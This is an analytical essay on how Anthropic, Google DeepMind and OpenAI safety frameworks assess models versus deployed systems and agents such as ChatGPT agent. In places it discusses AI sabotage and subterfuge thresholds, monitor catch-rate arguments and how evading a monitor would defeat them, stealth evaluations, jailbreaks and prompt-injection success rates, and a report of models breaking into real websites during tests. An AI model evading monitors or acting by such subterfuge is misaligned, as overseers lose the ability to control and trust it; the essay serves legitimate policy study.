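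OpenAI's scope rule is vaguely worded but stronger on this point, because a significant change in how people can use an existing model can require a new assessment before launch. Anthropic's rule is stronger in another respect, since every public model comes up for review at least twice a year, whether or not anyone at the company thinks something important has changed.

Anthropic does sometimes consider wider access when it releases a new model. It described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "two configurations" of one model and covered both in one system card. There, it noted that making Fable 5 generally available opened new pathways to harm.

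### "Capability or usage threshold"

The policy's table of thresholds has the heading "Capability or usage threshold". All four entries begin with "AI systems", but they depend on use to very different degrees.

| Threshold | What decides whether an AI reaches it | Does actual use matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Whether it can significantly help people with basic technical training | No |
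| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Whether it can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts | No |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | How far people rely on it, what sensitive assets it can reach, and a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge | Yes |
| Automated research and development | Whether it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or whether AI progress has doubled in speed | Only for the speed of progress |

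Usage matters most in the misalignment threshold. Anthropic applies it to AI systems that are "highly relied on", have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and have some capacity for goal-directed action and subterfuge. Together these must make it plausible that the AI could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. An AI can meet the threshold without having this as a goal. Version 3.0 called the threshold "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", which is perhaps clearer.

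Two of those conditions depend on the deployment, so the same weights can be above the threshold in one deployment and below it in another. Heron in a public chat window is below the threshold, however cunning it is, because it cannot reach any sensitive assets. If the developer lets Heron edit the code that trains its successor, and engineers start merging its changes with little checking, it may be above the threshold. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model could influence its successors' training and the evidence about their safety, and perhaps later inside governments.

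This creates a mismatch with the triggers. The developer could push Heron over the misalignment threshold just by changing its permissions. If it had already published an analysis of Heron, it is unclear whether it would have to publish a new one before the next Risk Report. The rule on internal models compares one model's risks with those of other models and doesn't clearly cover a model whose own risks have grown.

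The automated research threshold has two alternative tests. The substitution test requires that Anthropic's models be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, whether or not Anthropic actually replaces anyone. The developer could bring Heron under the misalignment threshold by removing its access to the training code, but that would not change the result of the substitution test.

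The other test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, it would grow by *g*² instead. In Anthropic's example, a threefold rise in computation and a threefold gain in efficiency make *g* = 9, so doubling the rate gives a yearly growth factor of 81.

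This threshold measures the world more than any model or system. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The same model, used in the same way, could therefore meet the threshold when chips are plentiful but not during a shortage. Anthropic uses this rule because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is evidence against that. But a developer can't tell whether a model meets the threshold by examining the model.

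None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, without a fixed threshold, and version 3 dropped the category. A coding agent that was very good at breaking into networks would not reach any threshold for that ability alone, although OpenAI could rate its model High or Critical for the same ability.

### How deployment enters the August 2026 estimate

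Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, shows how much a risk estimate can depend on things outside the weights. Its misalignment analysis concentrates on Mythos 5 and Model 2, a model that Anthropic uses only internally.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out the structure of the argument. Anthropic divides misalignment into three forms: the kind it already knows about, an unknown severe kind that would show up across many inputs, and an unknown severe kind that appears only in narrow conditions. For each form,

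risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent),

and the total is the sum of the three. The first factor mostly concerns the model. The second depends partly on what the model can reach, and the third depends almost entirely on the system and the people watching it. A developer could therefore change its estimate substantially without retraining anything.

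Anthropic treats its staff's use of the models separately from customers' use, although the weights are the same. For known and narrow-condition misalignment, it considers catastrophic harm less likely from external use than from internal use. But it thinks it is only "somewhat likely" that it could contain harm from external use, whereas it thinks most threats from internal use are "likely" to be mitigated. The internal safeguards include automated review of logs, sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block some actions.

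Much of the case for internal use is that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times to do serious damage, and monitors would probably catch at least one attempt. If a monitor had a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one of twenty. The argument is much weaker if a model that evades the monitor once can do so every time, and it fails completely where no monitor is running. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, since it discovered that its models had broken into real websites during tests only when it reviewed old records.

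Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating for this threat from "very low" in February to "low". In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. So the rise partly reflects Anthropic's judgement of how well it understands its models, not just a measured increase in their ability.

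The report's section on biological weapons shows more clearly how a deployment setting can change the estimate. Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that might help someone make such a weapon, and it first deployed models with this protection in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on exchanges with contractors until April 2026. The August report disclosed the gap and downgraded Anthropic's February verdict. Capability tests on the weights could not have found the gap, because it concerned which conversations the classifiers covered.

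Internal use can also reveal behaviour that tests before deployment miss. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, in monitored use. Long tasks with network access had been hard to test in advance.

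### Reporting on a schedule, and who sets it

The contractor gap is probably the best argument for periodic reports. A one-off assessment in May 2025 would have described the filters as Anthropic designed them, and Anthropic would have had no set occasion to check them again until a new model arrived. Regular reports require the company to recheck arrangements it might otherwise assume were working.

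Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, add two more reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They note that under the old rules, crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, which gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. A report that is due regardless of thresholds weakens this incentive. They also welcome the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before any release. They were at first quite negative about version 3, mainly because it dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause when it couldn't keep risks acceptable, but their overall view is favourable. thezvi was also sceptical at first, but became favourable after seeing how much Anthropic had disclosed.

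The obvious weakness is that Anthropic controls the timing and scope of its Risk Reports. It published the first in February 2026, alongside version 3.0, and the next nearly six months later, close to the maximum gap the policy allows. thezvi complains that even the 30-day lag before publication is now a long time. Whether an internal model is in scope, and whether a model needs a separate analysis between reports, depends on what Anthropic "determines" and what it considers "significantly" more capable or risky. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve a report only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is just as risky.

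Anthropic can also change the thresholds. It issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026, revising the automated research threshold twice and the novel weapons threshold once. Some of these changes were real clarifications, but thezvi now expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle.

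The policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated research threshold. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, though thezvi notes that it did not request one for the August report. Williams and Freund say that without outside review, Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework".

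Anthropic has gone further than required by inviting reviews from METR. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

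METR had much better access for its next review, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That finding matters because the policy requires outside review only if Anthropic itself concludes that its models have reached the automated research threshold.

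## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: models identified by training run

Google's main safety framework applies to models, and Google identifies a model by the training run that gave it its basic abilities. Google considers systems mostly when it tests a model, because it tries to anticipate what people will build with it. A new agent product built on unchanged weights has no clear place in the process, although its safeguards may need a review if the model has already reached a dangerous level of ability.

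Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported in late September that it was still the newest edition. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, points out that the text now refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind", the company's AI laboratory. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google does not seem to have written a separate framework for its legal duties.

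### What counts as the same model

According to the glossary, different versions of an AI are one model if their base capabilities come mainly from the "same foundational training run". Google does not define that phrase, but it presumably means pre-training, the stage in which a network learns from a very large amount of data. Later stages, called post-training, teach the network to follow instructions, refuse some requests or use tools. If Heron's developer post-trained one version for chat and another for coding, the two would still count as one model.

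A small model trained to imitate Heron would be harder to classify, because it would have its own training run but most of its abilities would come from Heron's. The framework might not cover it anyway, because Google defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose reasoning and agentic abilities come close to or exceed those of Google's other models.

The definition does not depend on scaffolds, tools or permissions, so Heron in a chat window and Heron with access to a bank account are the same version of the same model. This is a sensible way to define a model, and it is a problem only because Google also uses versions to decide when to test again.

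### The thresholds

Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, at which "frontier AI models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. There are seven levels in all.

| Level | What puts a model at this level | Recommended security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
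| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (tracked) | It helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | None specified |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (critical) | It helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber (critical) | It helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
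| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | It can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | It understands its setting and evades basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | None specified |
| Research acceleration (critical) | People have used it to speed up AI development, and progress has accelerated substantially | Level 3 |
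| Research automation (critical) | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research institute, on which higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers. Google added level 2+, which combines RAND's level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

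Google mentions "models or systems" when it explains what a critical level is, but it sets each level at the minimum capabilities a *model* needs to cause severe harm. The rating therefore applies to the model, even though the system may cause the harm. OpenAI's thresholds work in much the same way.

### When a model needs an assessment

Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it carries out a "critical capability assessment" to find out how close the model is to each threshold. Most of the evidence comes from early warning evaluations, which test for the abilities a threshold describes, and Google can also use outside evaluations and expert judgement. It may skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google doesn't identify this body, and the GovAI commentary objects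 that readers cannot tell who is responsible for which decision or who can block a release.

Later versions of the same model get a lighter check, a "material capability change assessment", typically after a post-training run. Google looks at the version's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run short forms of the early warning evaluations. A full reassessment follows only if both of these conditions hold:

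- The version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
- Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

Suppose Heron's developer follows these rules, assesses Heron in March and post-trains a new version in June. If the June version is only better at translation, the developer can reasonably skip the full assessment. If it has become good at finding software flaws, both conditions probably hold. Requiring a belief about risk avoids a lot of pointless testing, but the developer has to form that belief before running the full tests that would show whether it is right.

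### A new product on an old model

In September the developer launches the always-on assistant on the June weights. It has done no new post-training, so nothing prompts the usual check, and there is arguably no new "version" of Heron to check. Even if somebody at the company did look, Heron's origin, size and benchmark scores would be the same as in June and would not show that Heron can now pay bills.

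Several provisions could be read generously to cover the assistant, but none clearly obliges Google to assess a product before launch. Google runs its risk process "as appropriate" both before and after deployment, and the word "typically" allows for change assessments on other occasions. When it identifies risks, it considers its models' "affordances", a term that usually covers the tools and access a model has. It also monitors models after release.

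The rules are stricter if Heron has already reached a threshold. For misuse risks, Google then allows an external deployment only after it has judged the remaining risk acceptable, given the safeguards and the scope of the deployment. The assistant could count as a new deployment, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. However, the glossary defines external deployments as "model releases", and Heron has already been released, so the developer could argue that its earlier review still applied.

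If Heron is below every threshold, it is acceptable under the framework for "further development and deployment" in any product. Google reasons that such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is a fair inference if the March tests accurately showed what Heron could do inside later systems. If they didn't, the mistake could last until the next full assessment. OpenAI's rule on changed deployment conditions or Anthropic's twice-yearly reports might reveal it sooner, but Google has no equivalent for a model below all the thresholds.

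### Testing for systems that do not exist yet

Google tries to address this problem in its tests. It aims to give the model suitable scaffolding, computation and other additions to assess the systems "that will likely be produced with the model". The choice of additions depends on the threat behind each threshold. For the cyber level, testers would presumably consider the tools an attacker would give Heron, rather than those in a customer's email assistant.

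The assessment is therefore partly a forecast about products and attackers' tools, because testers must guess which scaffolds people will use months later. The word "likely" also sets a somewhat lower standard than OpenAI's aim of approximating everything an attacker could extract. Testing with an unusual scaffold that works very well would fit OpenAI's aim better than Google's.

Google allows a margin for error by setting an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next assessment. Suppose a score of 60 on some test corresponds to the critical level and the alert threshold is 50. Heron scores 45 in March, and by September a better scaffold has added 10 points. Heron is now past the alert threshold, but the developer won't know unless it tests again. If the scaffold had added 20 points, Heron would be past the critical level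 too. Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is using up the margin, but it sets no timetable.

The forecast could also miss ordinary uses. The EU's Code of Practice, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use elicitation methods that match both the capabilities of potential attackers and the context in which they expect people to use the model. Google's phrase about likely systems could cover both, but Google ties it to threat scenarios, so it fits attackers' systems better than customers'.

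### Internal use and the purpose of a deployment

Google mostly disregards its own employees' use of a model when it assesses misuse. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders. For AI research and misalignment risks, though, a model that has reached a threshold needs a review before any "high-risk internal deployment".

An internal deployment's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Google's examples of high-risk purposes are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. So if Heron has reached one of these thresholds, its developer can let staff ask it about holiday policy without a review, but needs a review before letting it rebuild the company's access controls, even if Heron has had no further training. This is the framework's clearest case of a new use requiring a new decision about safeguards.

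The review applies only to a model that has reached a threshold, but the framework firmly requires an assessment only before the first *external* deployment. If the developer kept Heron in-house for six months and used it to automate research, the developer might not yet have done the assessment that would show Heron needed a review. Google's general promise to manage risk throughout development may fill this gap in practice, but the framework leaves the timing to Google.

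The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness also depends partly on the setting. Whether Heron can evade "basic oversight mechanisms" depends on what those mechanisms are, and Google does not describe them. The GovAI commentary calls the definition "notably vague" and raises the question of which tests Google will use. Once a model reaches this level, Google must periodically reassess the remaining misalignment risk, taking high-risk internal deployments into account, but Google doesn't say how often.

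### Acceleration as a property of the workflow

The research acceleration level depends even more directly on use. A model reaches this level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially sped up as a result. Heron could therefore be below the level in January and above it in December, with the same weights, if researchers spent the year building it into their work. Anthropic's acceleration test also depends on use, but Anthropic sets a figure, a doubling of the rate of progress, while Google doesn't define "substantially".

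Google may use evidence about its own rate of progress, as well as test scores, to judge whether a model has reached either research level. It says most tests need to be conservative because outsiders may try much harder than its testers to draw out a dangerous ability. But it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so if the model isn't speeding up Google's own research much, it probably isn't doing so elsewhere either. This argument is reasonable as long as Google is near the front of the field and uses its models well.

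Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Stolen weights would therefore be less useful to a thief, which Google gives as a reason not to recommend very costly protection. It recommends security level 3, one below the level for full automation.

The argument has some force, because a thief who took Heron's weights would not get the developer's experiment software, internal data or trained staff. But the most likely thief might be a state or a rival laboratory that already has its own research workflows, and the weights could be the main thing it lacks. The argument also seems to imply that workflows deserve more protection, since they supply much of the benefit, but Google's definition of security mitigations covers only the theft or unauthorised modification of weights. Google also doesn't make the same allowance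 for full automation, although a model that replaced a whole team would need a good deal of software around it too.

### What changed between versions

Google published version 1.0 of the framework in May 2024, version 2.0 in February 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind announced that version 3.0 would extend safety case reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the framework's capability levels for advanced AI research. A safety case is a structured argument that the developer has reduced a risk to an acceptable level.

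The April 2026 update, version 3.1, changed several rules for when and how Google tests. It differs from version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) as follows.

| Rule | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reassessment of a later version | Needed if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Needed only if Google also believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk |
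| Occasions for checking whether abilities have changed | Could include the end of pre-training or post-training | Typically the end of post-training |
| Test setup | Scaffolding and other additions | Also names computation, and ties the setup to specific threats |
| Internal deployments that may need a review | Large-scale | High-risk |

Version 3.0 gave the possibility that a change had undermined Google's reasoning as the explanation for reassessing, whereas version 3.1 makes that possibility a condition for reassessing. The new process is easier to understand, as the GovAI commentary finds, but it also gives Google more discretion to decide that a new version does not need the full tests.

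The change from "large-scale" to "high-risk" internal deployments is probably an improvement, because a few copies of Heron that controlled the company's security systems could do more damage than thousands that summarise meetings. However, the new wording requires Google to recognise which uses are dangerous, whereas scale is fairly easy to measure.

### How Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

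Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied version 3.0 of the framework to Gemini 3 Pro, then a new model. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on a "similar earlier version" of the model. It judged that the final version had not materially changed, so it relied on those results and ran only limited extra tests. Outside testers also evaluated an earlier version.

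The cyber assessment was explicitly about systems. Google asked how much the model, "if integrated into an AI system", could reduce the cost of a major cyberattack. Its staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final objective. Experts estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. In a simplified version of this calculation,

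total saving = Σ (phase's share of the cost) × (fraction of that phase's cost AI removes).

If exploiting a flaw made up 40% of an attack's cost and AI halved that expense, the attack would cost 20% less. Google used the modelling to interpret its test results. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older version of Google's cyber test but completed none of the 13 in the newer version from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not the critical level.

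Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any other alert threshold that Google reported. It did better than the Gemini 2.5 models on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but its overall score was well below the alert threshold. In the exploratory misalignment tests, an agent solved three of 11 situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges.

The biology result is harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it scored higher on one biology benchmark and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google explained that it had recalibrated the threshold to expected real-world harm instead of "model capability in isolation". The change is defensible and should bring the assessment closer to actual systems, but it also means that a model can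 fall below the threshold when a similarly capable predecessor had reached it.

Google announced in September 2026 that it was withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now, and gave it a limited release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which followed in October, covers parts of the surrounding system as well as the model, including protections that operate while people use Argon, monitoring after launch and a trusted access programme. It also has separate sections on elicitation for cyber and manipulation tests.

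Two of the report's findings on AI research concern Google's workflow more than the model's weights. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved. Both findings could change if Google's researchers reorganised their work around the same model.

### Agent products

Google DeepMind publishes its framework results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. One card can cover many products. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for example, links to the Gemini app, the research assistant NotebookLM and Antigravity, an agentic coding product. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its own rating, but Google's framework doesn't require Google to do the same for Antigravity. It is unclear whether Google has assessed any agent product separately anyway.

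Google DeepMind assessed Deep Think separately under the framework and gave it its own model card. Deep Think is a variant with stronger reasoning that uses more computation on hard problems. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reports a score of 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's process is designed to detect jumps like this, but it can more easily miss a change that only gives a model new access.

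Robots show how much access can change what a model can do. The October post *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes Argon controlling a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. To learn to throw away soda cans, Argon practised in a simulation it had built of a pedal bin. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a separate safety framework that Google DeepMind is developing for robots controlled by Gemini. That framework combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards to prevent accidents, so it covers the robot and its surroundings as well as the model.

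## ChatGPT agent: an agent product with its own risk rating

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, it treated the product as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) described it as the first product OpenAI had classified this way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) confirms the rating and describes the product's tools and safeguards. But many of the tests behind the ratings used the model in a different setup from the one customers received, and the results don't show how much of the added risk came from the tools.

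### A new model with its own computer

ChatGPT agent combined a set of tools with a new model from the same family as o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released that spring. It took over the work of two earlier agent products, Operator, which used websites by clicking and typing, and deep research, which read large numbers of web pages and wrote reports. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal and direct API access, all of which the agent used on a virtual computer. Users could also add connectors, which let the agent read from services such as Gmail and GitHub.

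OpenAI limited what the agent could do. The terminal could download only images and certain datasets, and OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not steal data from it. The agent asked for confirmation before it bought something or sent an email, and on sensitive sites it paused if the user stopped watching. These precautions mostly guard against ordinary mistakes and prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. OpenAI does not cite them as a factor in the capability ratings.

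| Category | Rating | OpenAI's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Treated as High | Small gains over models that were already close to the threshold |
| Cybersecurity | Below High | About the same performance as o3 |
| AI self-improvement | Not treated as High | No improvement on software engineering and AI research tasks |

### Why OpenAI chose High

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution. It had no "definitive evidence" that the agent had reached the High threshold, which is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Five months earlier, OpenAI had written in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that its models were "on the cusp" of this ability. It reasoned that each improvement since then might look minor, but several together could take a model past the threshold. This seems right to me as policy, because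 a developer that compared each model only with the previous one could cross a threshold without noticing.

The test scores alone would hardly have justified the rating. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about failed virology experiments, though all the models beat the average human score of 40%. It had the best score of any model on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but fell short of the median expert's 42%.

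Outside testers found clearer signs of progress. Eight staff members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used a version of the agent with its refusals largely trained away. It performed at about o3's level on most tasks but did better when a task required finding and combining several sources. It correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample was very small, though, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. On 15 hard virology questions, the agent failed just as o3 had.

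SecureBio's testers also found that the agent was better than earlier models at identifying the easiest ways to do the most harm, and could handle long, multi-part requests in one go. Seven other experts, who each used it for three to five hours, rated it close to a specialist at answering questions but weaker at tasks that required action, possibly because of technical glitches. It also made mistakes that could have set a semi-experienced person back by months. Experts from Signature Science, a national security company, found that the agent gave no significant help with designing new threats, and rated none of its attempts Critical.

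### What the tests ran on

The card covers several different objects under the one name "ChatGPT agent".

| Test | Setup |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own biology questions | Mostly a version that rarely refused, with web browsing |
| SecureBio's assessment | A version that rarely refused, used through ChatGPT |
| Cybersecurity | The model in a research harness with hacking tools, without web browsing |
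| AI self-improvement | Mostly the model with coding tools |
| Resistance to prompt injection | The model's behaviour, without the product's other defences |
| Attempts to defeat the biology safeguards | Pre-release versions of the product, with early safeguards |

The cybersecurity rating is essentially a rating of the model, because OpenAI's tests did not involve the product's connectors or a user's logged-in accounts. OpenAI gave the model more than 100 hacking puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The model scored slightly above o3 and o4-mini (a smaller reasoning model) on university-level puzzles and slightly below them on the others. OpenAI also built two simulated networks, and none of the three models could break through either one without partial solution code.

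OpenAI's published figures for prompt injection, the risk most specific to the product, also cover only the model. In the visual browser, the agent ignored irrelevant or malicious instructions 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the version of Operator based on o3. But it resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it out, compared with 75% for that version of Operator. The monitors, confirmations and network limits should have stopped some of the remaining attacks, but OpenAI gave no success rate for the combined defences.

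An accident during SecureBio's tests shows why the setup matters. Partway through, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running long chains of searches and code. It then scored below o3 on two sets of questions. OpenAI does not say whether the model's weights had also changed. If they hadn't, the change in the surrounding software took the same model from beating o3 to losing to it, though on different questions.

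### Safeguards that came with the rating

To meet the framework's requirements for a High rating, OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to answer only in general terms when biological information could be used for good or harm. It also added two monitors that cover all of the agent's traffic, including its tool calls. The first, a fast classifier, checks whether content concerns biology and, if so, passes it to the second, a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see it. OpenAI also added human review, account bans and rewards for people who found ways past the protections, and planned looser limits for vetted researchers.

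The classifier caught 96% of biology content in a test based on ordinary traffic. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. Since content has to pass through both, a rough estimate for hard cases is

0.96 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80,

or about 80% caught, assuming that the two monitors' errors are unrelated. The model's own training is a further barrier: it gave safe responses to about 88% of the difficult prompts that biology experts had written to defeat it. OpenAI's larger argument is that making a weapon would take weeks or months of persistent questions, which would give the company time to notice and ban the user.

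The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks on the agent, meaning methods that work across many harmful requests. OpenAI could reproduce them in early versions and patched all seven, but at publication it had yet to give the institute the updated system for further testing. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the product and got past some of the defences but never all of them. It warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use could be a single point of failure.

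OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, helped novices. Contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology took quizzes on making abrin, a plant toxin, and anthrax, with and without the product. With it, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, and the results are good evidence against one, but a smaller benefit remains possible. The results also apply to the system rather than the model, since a novice who got past the refusals and monitors might have learned much more.

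### Tools, training or both

OpenAI's launch post attributes the High rating to "the model's increased capabilities". The same post says that the expanded tools and wider user base raised the product's overall risk, but in reference to hijacking and private data rather than biology. SecureBio's results suggest that the tools mattered for biology too, because the agent outperformed o3 mainly where it could search and combine sources. But web access can't be the whole explanation, since o3 could also browse.

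Separating the two effects would take four tests: the old and the new model, each with the old and the new tools. If *S*(model, tools) is the score on some task, then

effect of the tools = *S*(old, new) − *S*(old, old)

effect of the model = *S*(new, old) − *S*(old, old).

Any remaining gain in *S*(new, new) comes from the combination, for example because training taught the new model to use the new tools well. OpenAI compared some models with and without browsing but did not report how o3 performed with the agent's full set of tools, so readers of the card can't separate the effects.

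The launch post's comparison on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, has the same problem. ChatGPT agent scored 27.4%, well ahead of o3 and o4-mini, but it had a browser, a terminal and up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while the older models had only Python scripts and 100,000 tokens. On the hacking puzzles, where OpenAI turned browsing off for every model, the new model had almost no advantage. I suspect the biology rating mostly reflected a model that was better at using tools.

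OpenAI soon treated gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model, as High in biology too, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", so the High rating evidently did not depend on the agent's particular set of tools. In August 2026, OpenAI added to ordinary ChatGPT models that it treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Later models have passed the agent's 2025 scores, which are now mainly useful as a record of how OpenAI assessed an agent.

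### How OpenAI had assessed Operator and deep research

The two earlier products came out under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, with its Low and Medium levels.

| | Operator (January 2025) | Deep research (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o with further training to use a computer | An early version of o3 trained to browse |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Low | Medium |
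| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium |
| Ratings carried over from an earlier model | Cybersecurity and persuasion | None |

For Operator, OpenAI considered which risks a browser could plausibly change. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) carries over GPT-4o's ratings for cybersecurity and persuasion and reports new tests in the other two categories. Operator succeeded 1% of the time on tasks such as using biological design tools and ordering DNA. It reached the right page of a genome database in all ten attempts but never copied the first 60 letters of the sequence correctly, because it had to read them from a screenshot.

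The same weakness affected the autonomy tests. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model it was built from. Better instructions raised Operator's rate only to 30%. So the Low rating partly reflected the awkwardness of using a computer through screenshots and a cursor. This was fair for the product, but someone who stole the weights would not have been limited to that interface. In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced the model in Operator with one based on o3 and kept the same layered approach to safety.

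OpenAI could not rely on earlier ratings in the same way for deep research, because it had not yet released o3. It ran a full set of tests in all four categories, with and without browsing where that made sense, and also tested a research version without the final safety training. Of the two early assessments, this one is much more like a standard assessment of a new model, even though the product was an agent.

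### When the test answers are online

Web access made the results harder to interpret, because many of the hacking puzzles came from public competitions and people had posted the solutions. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* reports that deep research solved 55% of university-level puzzles without browsing and 91% with it, given 12 attempts at each puzzle. OpenAI checked the records and found that in many attempts the model had come across crucial steps or the answer.

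| Puzzle level | Success per attempt with browsing | After removing attempts that found hints or answers |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| University | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

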